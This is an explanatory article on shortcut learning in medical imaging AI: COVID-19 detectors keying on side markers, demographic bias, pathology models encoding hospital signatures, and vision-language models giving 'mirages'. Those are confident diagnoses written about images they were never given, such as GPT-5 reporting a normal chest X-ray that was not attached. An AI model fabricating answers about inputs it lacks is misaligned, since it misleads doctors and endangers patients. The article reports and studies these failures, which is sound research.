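A more serious possibility was that the disease looked different in the two datasets. Doctors tend to publish X-rays with obvious signs of illness. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs, with no signs for a network to detect. The team relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. The Spanish cases could still have been milder on average than the published ones, but this result makes differences in disease less likely to explain the whole gap.

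The team then looked for the cues using heat maps, which mark the image regions said to have influenced a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted places where radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19: the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, the corners of the image and the diaphragm.

Next, the team trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive, and vice versa. The networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but they often changed the markers and borders too. The detectors usually assigned an altered image to the opposite class, so they must have used something the networks had changed. This result doesn't show whether they used the lungs or the markers, because the networks often changed both.

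To separate the two, the researchers manually swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The model's output is in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of COVID-19 to the probability of no COVID-19. The negative image's output rose from −13.86 to −0.01, so its predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's output fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of 98.7%.

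As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's output as much as swapping the marker did (p = 0.001), and only four raised the negative image's output more (p = 0.005).

Shoulder position had a similar effect. The shoulders tended to appear at the upper edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. When the team moved the shoulders of a negative image into its top corners, the network's output rose from −11.24 to −4.77, which corresponds to a rise in predicted probability from about 0.0013% to 0.8%. This increase was again larger than those from nearly all random patches (p = 0.005), but the network would still have called the image negative. These tests on single images show that the network relied on markers and shoulder position, but they don't measure how many of its predictions would change without them.

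Other COVID-19 studies point to how datasets were put together. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that can detect only one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The study found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

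*Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* reports on networks trained on data from a single Spanish source. Their internal sensitivity was only 0.59 to 0.71, but their scores stayed fairly steady on outside data. For a task this hard, developers should probably have been more worried than pleased by an internal AUC of 0.99.

### Drops that have other causes

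*Mask of Truth* (2025) tested whether a lower external score reliably indicates a shortcut. The researchers trained some networks on images with the relevant organ removed, leaving only shortcuts to learn. As expected, these networks scored close to 0.5 on outside data. But networks trained on the organ alone, without markers or image borders, often did about as badly. Differences in patients, equipment or labels can evidently lower a score sharply even when the network uses only the right part of the body.

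A model may also rank outside patients well but need a different threshold. *NeuroPlast* (2026) reports a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou and tested on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%, although its AUC was still 0.949. It detected 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but correctly cleared only 59.4% of the healthy patients, so a higher threshold might fix much of the problem. The same study reports a more serious failure in a skin cancer model. When the model was trained in Vienna and tested in Barcelona, its sensitivity for melanoma fell from 45.2% to 18.6%.

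The choice of outside hospital also matters. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) compared ten models trained on a British national collection. The models did only slightly worse at a British hospital trust that had contributed no training data, but they did poorly on data from other countries. A developer who had tested only at the British trust would have reported a successful external test.

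### Shortcuts that both hospitals share

The chest drain is the simplest example of a shortcut that travels between hospitals. Suppose a network recognises drains perfectly and nothing else, and that 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, compared with 5% of other patients. The formula for a score with two values gives

AUC = (1 + 0.80 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.875

The network would reach 0.875 at every hospital with similar practices, so it would pass external tests there without ever finding an untreated patient.

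DeGrave and colleagues made the same argument about COVID-19. If more men than women in both datasets have the disease, a network that recognises sex will do better than chance in both without detecting any sign of infection. The team tested whether networks trained on one dataset could recognise such cues in the other. Networks trained to identify a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, reached AUCs of at least 0.949. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both datasets.

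A cue can raise an external score only if it remains recognisable and its link with the disease points the same way in both places. The link for beam direction did not. According to the preprint, 58.1% of the positive Spanish collection were front-entry images, compared with 4.7% of the negative one. In Dataset I, the order was reversed, with 26% in GitHub-COVID and 40% in ChestX-ray14. Using only the rule "front entry means COVID-19", a network trained on Dataset II would get an AUC of about 0.77 on that dataset and about 0.43 on Dataset I. Beam direction would therefore have lowered the external score, though shoulder position could have raised it.

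DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They reasoned that half of it disappeared on outside data and that shared shortcuts explained part of the rest. The claim about shared shortcuts is plausible, but they didn't measure how much those shortcuts contributed. Their more general point holds whatever the amount, since shortcuts can account for an unknown part of an external AUC, whether it is 0.76 or 0.95.

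### Age, sex and race

Demographic cues are likely to carry over to other hospitals because all patients have an age and a sex, and both leave traces in the body. Race is harder to explain. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, reported that networks can recover a patient's self-reported race from scans. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* summarises the team's findings. The predictions held up in external tests and for several types of scan, and differences in age or tissue density didn't account for them. No single region of the image carried the information. The networks could predict race even from images too degraded for experts to recognise as medical images, so a doctor can't see whether a model is using race.

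*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) disputes part of this. In ultrasound videos of the heart, networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at another institution. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well. Experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the patient population. Ultrasound of the heart may carry less information about race than a chest X-ray does, so both findings can be right. But if a network infers race indirectly, its predictions will transfer only to hospitals where those characteristics differ between racial groups in the same way.

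These findings show that information about race is available to a disease detector, but not that the detector relies on it. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) present evidence that models treat groups differently. They trained networks on three American collections, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in total. They then measured how often the networks labelled ill patients "no finding". If a hospital used such a model to sort its queue, patients mislabelled this way would wait longest.

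In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three collections with data on race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Training on all three collections together didn't remove the pattern for women and young patients. In ChestX-ray14, however, men and patients over 80 were missed most often. That collection had very few patients over 80, and it comes from a research hospital that admits people because they have a disease under study there.

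The groups with more missed illness also had fewer false alarms. The team took this as evidence that the networks called these patients healthy too often, and were not just less accurate for them. But the same pattern can arise when a network reads the lungs equally well in every group. As with the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and NIH, the same finding in the lungs means a lower chance of illness in a group where illness is rarer. If illness is rarer among the young, a well-calibrated model that takes age into account will clear some young patients whom it would flag if they were older, so it will miss more of the illness among the young and raise fewer false alarms.

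This probably explains some of the age gap, since Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that far fewer of the under-20s were ill. But the gap still harms the young patients who are ill, because they wait longer. For race and insurance, the labels may also be biased, because they come from doctors' reports. If doctors miss more disease in Black patients, the recorded rate for them is too low. A network that learns that rate repeats the doctors' mistake and is scored as correct, because the test labels contain the same mistake.

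Large gaps also appear in newer systems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model trained on both images and text. The share of ill patients that the model labelled "no finding" differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

### Do corrections for fairness travel?

Developers can try to close such gaps during training, for example by giving more weight to patients from neglected groups. They can also train a second network to predict a patient's group from the first network's internal values, and train the first to make that prediction fail, so that it learns to discard information about the group.

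Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared these methods in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR for four detection tasks and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the model missed.

With ordinary training, the gap for an enlarged heart was 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several of the corrections nearly closed it on the internal test, with similar AUCs. In every setting, models with a high internal AUC also tended to have a high external AUC, but this pattern did not hold for fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient group, the models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR were less fair elsewhere, and in three more, internal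 and external fairness were only weakly linked.

In one of the study's examples, a model trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at nearly the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, so a model that had looked fair now missed illness more often in women. Reporting only the overall AUC from the external test would have hidden this difference.

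Yang and colleagues also asked which model a developer should choose without data from the next hospital. Choosing the model whose internal values contained the least information about the patient's group worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups at the original hospital. This makes sense, because a network can't rely on information it doesn't have. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) found something similar with a simpler method. Altering the training images made demographics harder to detect and the results fairer.

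Yang and colleagues report an advantage averaged over 42 settings, many of which share the same data. The p-values, as small as 10⁻⁹⁴, seem to come from comparing repeated resamplings of those settings. If so, they greatly overstate how certain the advantage is. The corrections also involved a trade-off, because for the "no finding" label, models with smaller gaps between groups in missed illness tended to have larger gaps in calibration. The same predicted probability then corresponded to different actual frequencies in different groups.

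### When repeated local testing is enough

If a model's internal scores and fairness do not carry over reliably to a new hospital, that hospital could test the model on its own patients and keep testing it. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026), which deals with tuberculosis and silicosis in southern Africa's former miners, warns that accuracy predictably falls when the patients who need a model differ from those it was trained on. Yang and colleagues want hospitals to monitor every model continuously, overall and by patient group.

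A stronger version of this view is that a hospital doesn't need to know which cues a model uses. If the model keeps finding the disease in that hospital's patients, a cue that is unreliable elsewhere does no harm there. Local tests also catch problems that nobody has thought of, which a search for shortcuts can miss because it usually starts from a list of suspected cues.

This view is right if the test patients are like those for whom the model will be used, the correct diagnosis comes from a source independent of the cue, and there are enough cases. A hospital can sometimes meet the first condition without knowing anything about shortcuts. For example, it might test a collapsed-lung detector only on X-rays taken before treatment. These show no chest drains, so a network that relies on drains will fail. If the hospital instead tests on whatever X-rays are in its archive, the network will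 score well every year because the drains are visible in the treated patients.

The second condition is harder to meet. When the labels come from local doctors' reports, the test can't detect that a model misses the same patients the doctors missed, and repeating the test doesn't help. The hospital needs better evidence of who was ill, such as a CT scan or the patient's later history.

The number of cases is a problem even for large hospitals. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly

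1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 ill patients

If 1% of patients have the disease, that takes about 13,800 X-rays. To get an equally precise figure for a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, with the same disease rate, the hospital needs about 138,000. Many hospitals would need years to collect that many, and by then might have replaced the model or the scanner.

A local test also measures accuracy only for the period in which its images were taken. Suppose a model relies on the hospital's side markers, and the hospital buys a new set the week after a successful annual test. The model could then do badly for most of a year before the next test reveals it. More frequent tests shorten the delay, but each has fewer cases. If staff know that the model responds to markers, they can test it on images with the new markers before anyone uses those markers on patients.

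## Do vision-language and foundation models base their answers on the image?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A doctor can show it a chest X-ray, ask whether there is fluid around the lungs, and then ask a follow-up question. Questions often contain clues to the answer, so the model can sometimes answer correctly without using the image. Current models do use images, but their test scores don't show how often the image affects the answer.

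Most vision-language models are foundation models, large networks that developers adapt to many tasks. Other foundation models take only images. In pathology, an image-only model converts each patch, a small square of a digitised tissue slide, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers then train a small classifier on the embeddings for each new task, such as recognising a type of cancer.

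Researchers usually test a single-purpose classifier by computing its AUC on held-out images. They usually test a vision-language model by the percentage of questions it answers correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions about images, often multiple choice. This adds two ways to score well for the wrong reason. The wording of a question or its answer options can give the answer away, and the web text used in training may include a public benchmark's questions and answers. Image-only foundation models have a different problem, because any information about the hospital in their embeddings also reaches every classifier that developers build on them.

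### Questions with no image attached

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models with no image attached. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from radiology to geography. The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident answers more than 60% of the time on average instead of pointing out that the image was missing. GPT-5 wrote a full report of a normal chest X-ray and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan, though neither had been given an image.

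The team calls such an answer a mirage. It differs from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model describes a false detail in an image it was given. When the researchers added a common benchmark instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models gave mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

The exact rates depend on how the team counted mirages. GPT-5 judged the responses and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, so a general answer that described no image would also have counted. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' ordinary chat interfaces than in the programming interfaces used for the experiment, but that difference disappeared when the prompt stated that one file was attached.

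The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching an image. The model gave more disease diagnoses than normal findings and refusals combined, including heart attacks and melanomas that would need urgent action. The team had told it that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which probably encouraged it to give one. But hospital software could easily send a prompt with the same false statement after an upload fails.

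### What a mirage score measures

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

MicroVQA is a benchmark of 1,042 questions about microscope images, each with five options. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly (456) without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without images, is 43.8 / 61.5, or 71%. On average, the four models tested kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, and the medical benchmarks had some of the highest mirage scores.

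Asadi and colleagues say that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the improvement from adding them, but some of their own counts don't fit this claim. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 32.1% of the MicroVQA questions (335) without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points and the mirage score is only 47%. These counts come from a later part of the paper and may reflect a separate run, but they suggest that the scores vary more than the average implies.

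Guessing also raises the mirage score. A model that picks at random from five options gets 20% right. Compared with an accuracy of 61.5%, that is already a mirage score of 33%, with no clues in the text at all. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies gives

(43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) = 57%

so a little over half of its advantage over guessing remained without the images. For yes/no questions, guessing does even better. A model with 80% accuracy on such questions would get a mirage score of about 63% by tossing a coin whenever the image was missing. VQA-RAD, one of the three medical benchmarks, consists of yes/no questions in the version the team used, which may explain part of the high medical scores. The team's own explanation is that medical answers follow population statistics more closely, so a model that knows the statistics needs the image less.

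A model can legitimately answer some medical questions without the image. Many describe the patient's age, symptoms and history, and a good doctor could often name the likely disease from those alone. A benchmark of such questions may be a fair test of medical knowledge but a poor test of how well a model reads images.

Other clues have nothing to do with medicine. ReXVQA contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion weights on 100,000 of these questions, with the X-rays removed. On a private test set, it beat all the frontier models (the most capable general models available) and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions and answer options must contain enough clues to produce a top score. But the small model had trained on this benchmark's own questions, so it could learn patterns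 that a radiologist would have no reason to know. Its success shows that the benchmark is flawed, but doesn't show that the frontier models used the same clues.

The team's remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image, and compares the models on the rest. With three models, this left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions. Lucky guesses account for many of the deletions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

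By design, all three models had answered the remaining questions wrongly without images. A model that gave the same answers with the images would score zero, and one that guessed again at random would score about 20%. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, the three models scored between 15.4% and 23.2%, so the images apparently helped them little. They scored 39.1% to 52.3% on MedXpertQA-MM, which has harder medical questions, and 67.1% to 72.8% on MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, so the images clearly helped on those two. On both, only two models swapped places, and their scores on the remaining questions were within about two points of each other, too close to rank them on some 500 questions.

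To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers have often told a model that the image is missing and asked it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower with that instruction than when the image was missing but the prompt didn't mention it. The usual check may therefore miss many of these questions.

### Changing the image instead of removing it

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor who suspects pneumonia from a fever and a cough still looks at the X-ray. The better test is to change the image and see whether the answer changes, as when testing whether a model relies on a cue it encodes.

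In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested six models on quiz questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. The team then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of these right without the image, compared with 20% expected from guessing and 66.3% with the image. GPT-4o got only 3.4% right without images because it usually refused to answer, which is safer even though it lowers the score.

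To find the source of the extra correct answers, the team replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%. It had apparently been using relationships among the original options, which may exist because question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. With images, the same replacement raised its accuracy to 90.9%, so it was also getting useful information from the images. Shuffling the options had a smaller effect. Without images, GPT-5 answered 10 fewer of the 175 questions correctly, which could be partly chance.

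For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They read this as a sign that the models match familiar images to familiar answers without really interpreting them, though they accept that some of the new images may have been harder to read. Their interpretation may be right, but the result also rules out that the models ignored the images. If GPT-5 had repeated its earlier answers, at most 16.7% of them could have matched the new correct options, so it must have changed its answer on at least 35% of the questions.

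### Rewording the question

A model that bases its answer on the image should give the same answer when the question is reworded. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested this with 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and 92,856 rewordings. A language model checked that each rewording would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. For example, "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" should always get the same answer.

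Across nine models, rephrasing a question flipped about 3% to 37% of yes-or-no answers. Replacing a medical term with a synonym changed 6% to 8% of answers, while slightly rewording how the question asked about a finding, for example as "Is there any sign of...", changed 25% to 35%. A doctor who rephrases a question and gets a different answer can't tell which answer to trust.

A model can also give stable answers while ignoring the image, for example by always answering "no". To check for this, Sadanandan and Behzadan asked 2,499 questions about whether a finding is present, replacing each X-ray with a blank grey image and then with another patient's X-ray.

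| Model | Same answer with a blank image | Answer changes with another patient's X-ray | Answers that flip after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 85.0% | 19.6% | 9.4% |
| MedGemma-4B | 66.4% | 30.8% | 18.2% |
| CheXagent | 71.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan see a trade-off in which the most consistent model depends least on the image, but three models are too few to establish that. In the paper's wider test on X-rays from the same Boston hospital, the order was the opposite, with the smaller MedGemma flipping less often than the larger one (6.7% against 10.6%).

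The figures for swapped X-rays also need a baseline. If a fraction p of patients have a finding, two randomly chosen patients have different correct answers with probability 2p(1 − p). For a finding in 10% of patients, that is 18%, so even a perfect model would change its answer only 18% of the time. MedGemma-27B changed its answer 19.6% of the time, which could mean that it makes little use of the image or only that most findings are rare. A fairer test would swap in only X-rays with a different correct answer.

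### Can the behaviour be read from inside the model?

Nobody can tell from a model's answer alone whether the image contributed to it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in the internal values of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage-like if it instead said that it couldn't answer.

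Mirage-like responses might differ from other responses only in topic, so the team reworded each question four times and kept cases where some wordings led to a mirage-like response about an image and others did not. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two kinds of response using the model's internal values while it had the image. On questions from VQA-RAD, where chance is 50%, the probe was right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 62% and 59% for a classifier that used only the words of the responses. On MedXpertQA, the probe for Ovis barely beat the words-only classifier (68% against 67%).

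A second kind of probe used the difference between the internal values with and without the image, and reached 97% and 96% on VQA-RAD. These results are less impressive than they sound because the labels came from comparing the model's responses with and without the image, and this probe received internal values from both runs.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages have two causes. In some cases the model answers from the text alone, and in others it builds something like a false image internally. They describe their evidence as correlational. The labels are also uncertain, because a model may give the same answer with and without an image when the image confirms what the text suggested. The probes show that a network encodes something related to mirages, but no one has yet shown that changing this encoding would stop mirages.

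### Why training allows mirages

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Developers usually train them to minimise cross-entropy, the same penalty that the pneumonia network lowered by recognising hospitals. Ahmed and colleagues prove that when the text of the question mostly determines the answer, the best model that ignores images has an average penalty only slightly higher than the best model that uses them. The difference equals the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

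Suppose the correct answer to a question is "no" for 95% of training images. A model that ignores the image and always gives "no" a probability of 95% has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.199. Using the image perfectly would reduce the loss to zero, an improvement of only 0.199. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, the image could reduce the loss by up to 0.693. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so nothing in training discourages the model from answering such questions.

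The team therefore added such examples. They showed each training question with its own image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind, and an unrelated image, and trained the models to decline to answer in the last three cases. On test inputs of those three types, the models gave mirages 45% to 88% of the time before this training and 3% to 18% afterwards. The test covered ten base models and ten kinds of image, including chest X-rays and pathology slides. Blank images no longer caused mirages, and most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the same kind, as when a doctor opens another patient's X-ray by mistake.

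The training also made the models decline some valid questions. In one model, the rate of such refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs that differed only in the random seed. A hospital would have to test the version it received, because another run of the same training might produce a model that refuses far more often.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MedVIGIL*, tested newer commercial models on a related failure. Radiologists wrote questions with false premises, such as a question about a finding that the image does not show, and the correct response was to reject the premise. A radiologist who had not helped to write the test failed to reject it on 5.8% of these questions. On a combined score for accuracy, safe refusal and use of the relevant image region, that radiologist scored 83.3. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 69.2, and GPT-4o scored 44.1,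 mainly because it accepted false premises. The comparison depends on one radiologist and on how the team weighted the parts of the score, and the results, published in May 2026, don't cover later models. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, GPT-4o was the model that most often refused to answer without an image, so such refusals evidently don't guarantee caution in other situations.

Language models can be almost as confident in dangerous wrong answers as in correct ones. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 language models on 200 radiology questions. The questions were text only, so the study concerns medical reasoning and not image reading. The team measured confidence from 0 to 100 by how consistently a model chose the same option when asked repeatedly. Confidence averaged 94.9 for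 correct answers and 87.8 for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. Letting the models use reports from a multi-step search of a radiology reference site raised accuracy from 73.5% to 78.1%, but the share of confident, dangerous errors stayed at 8.0%.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Image-only foundation models have no question to exploit, but they can still detect which hospital an image came from. Laboratories stain tissue with different chemicals and procedures and scan it with different machines, so slides from the same laboratory tend to look alike. Developers hoped that training on very large and varied collections would produce embeddings that describe the tissue and little else.

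To test this, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, gave ten foundation models 2,000 patches of tissue from five medical centres and five types of cancer, each in a different organ. For every patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

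Nine of the ten models scored below 1, meaning a patch's neighbours were more likely to share its centre than its cancer type. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. The best model, Virchow2, scored 1.2, which is modest because even random embeddings would score about 1, given that the cancer types and the centres divide the 2,000 patches in the same proportions. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the centre for 99.3% of patches, but the cancer type for only 83.0%.

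The team also checked whether this information caused errors. They classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, and examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. They limited this check to breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. Typically, breast tissue was labelled as colon because it looked like colon tissue from the same laboratory.

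This is evidence that a nearest-neighbour classifier relies on information about the centre, which it cannot avoid because it uses the whole embedding. A trained classifier can learn to ignore that information, at least if every centre supplies the same mix of diseases. *HERO* (2026), a paper on a newer pathology model, warns that any classifier built on such embeddings inherits the hospital information. That is true, but a trained classifier will not necessarily make errors because of it.

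Larger studies have found the same signatures. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) reports that simple linear methods could identify the source of a patch from the embeddings of every model tested. Kömen and colleagues later evaluated 20 models, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises their results. No model was fully robust, and robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 (on a different scale from the one above). Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), so more data seems to help. Kömen and colleagues also corrected the colours of the slides and then adjusted the embeddings to remove differences between centres, but performance still dropped from one centre to another even with both corrections. Other teams are trying to remove the signature more selectively. In *EXPOSE* (2026), for example, Witte, Lennartz and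 colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to find and switch off features linked to the scanner.

Most of these tests use single patches, but a pathologist diagnoses from a whole slide, which can contain thousands of patches. A classifier that combines many patches might average out the hospital's influence, or it might accumulate that influence because every patch on the slide carries the same stain. *HERO* identifies the main gap in current evaluations as the lack of robustness tests on whole slides with real clinical outcomes from several institutions.

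## What do undetected machine errors cost patients?

A model's wrong output harms a patient only through what people do next. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) divides the path to harm into five stages. A flaw in the data or design leads to a wrong output, a doctor responds to that output, the response changes the patient's tests or treatment, and the change causes injury or delay. A doctor who spots the error can stop it at the third stage. If nobody spots it, the error can go on to affect the patient's care, although it may still cause no harm.

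Research in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics examined a language model's errors and patients' outcomes. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of those recommendations, more than half, reached the final notes. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and reported no serious adverse events related to the model. Any harm from such recommendations was too rare or too mild for the trial to detect, or the model's good advice offset it.

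### Delay, needless treatment and repetition

Missed disease harms patients mostly by delaying their treatment. If a model that sorts X-rays by urgency misses a collapsed lung, the patient waits behind people who are less ill. If a model misses a small cancer at screening, the cancer can grow until the next appointment. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary scans, biopsies or treatment, and it takes up appointments that other patients need. Even correct outputs can cause harm if they lead to more referrals than the hospital can handle.

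Many errors cause no such harm. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* grades a CT model's errors by clinical importance, with 266 minor, 91 intermediate and 20 major. The minor errors included 70 missed cysts less than 5 mm across. All 20 major errors were missed findings, eight of them in the liver. In a Swedish lung screening pilot, *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, software analysed 990 scans and missed or underrated the findings in 29 cases, but none of these was a cancer that doctors later treated. Under newer criteria, all 29 cases counted as negative.

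Radiologists also make mistakes, but they don't all make the same ones, and the same radiologist may catch something one day that he or she missed on another. A model with fixed weights generally gives the same output for the same image in every hospital that runs it. If it has learned a shortcut, those hospitals will all tend to miss disease in the same kind of patient.

### An invented screening example

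Suppose a screening programme has 600 patients with cancer, and a model relies on a cue that is present in 540 of their images and absent from 60. The model finds 92% of the 540 cancers and half of the 60. Its overall sensitivity is

(0.92 × 540 + 0.5 × 60) / 600 = 0.878

or about 88%. The table compares it with a second model that has the same overall sensitivity but does equally well in both groups. All the numbers are invented.

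| | Cancers | Missed by the model that relies on the cue | Missed by the uniform model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 540 | 43 | 66 |
| Cue absent | 60 | 30 | 7 |
| Total | 600 | 73 | 73 |

Each model misses 73 cancers, so a test that reports only overall sensitivity gives them the same score. But the first model misses the cancer in 50% of cancer patients without the cue, compared with 12% for the second.

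The difference grows when patients come back for another screening. If the uniform model misses cancers at random each time, it will miss about 9 of the 600 cancers twice in a row (600 × 0.122²). The other model will miss more than 30 twice, because the 30 patients it missed for lack of the cue will probably still lack it. A second opinion from another hospital won't help these patients if that hospital runs the same model.

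A single hospital would have trouble noticing the pattern. If it sees 60 of these cancers a year, about six will lack the cue. The model will miss three of those six, while the uniform model would miss about one. Two extra missed cancers in a year would look like bad luck. Across 100 such hospitals, the model would miss 300 cancers without the cue every year, about 230 more than the uniform model.

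### Why a supervising doctor may not catch the error

Doctors are supposed to catch such errors. The American Medical Association, the largest association of American doctors, advises that AI should not operate without oversight by a health professional (Healthcare Brew, 2025). But a 3% probability of pneumothorax looks the same on the screen whether the model based it on the lungs or on the absence of a chest drain. The cases a model misses may also be difficult for doctors, as small untreated pneumothoraces are. Doctors who see a model's answer also tend to shift their own judgment towards it.

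This last problem is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured it by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which records how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

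The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
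| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow suggestions that were too high, which could lead to needless biopsies.

The drop is too large to be due to chance, but its size might differ in a clinic. Nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and a real product with that error rate might soon lose its users' trust. The higher percentages come from images where the suggestion was correct, so they don't show how well these radiologists would have done alone. The figure for very experienced readers is based on only five people.

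Even as a rough guide, the result suggests that doctors supervising the model in the screening example could miss many of its errors. Suppose doctors working alone would find 80% of the 30 cancers that the model missed because the cue was absent, leaving six undetected. If seeing the model's negative result cut that share to 20%, as wrong suggestions did among the inexperienced radiologists, they would leave 24 undetected.

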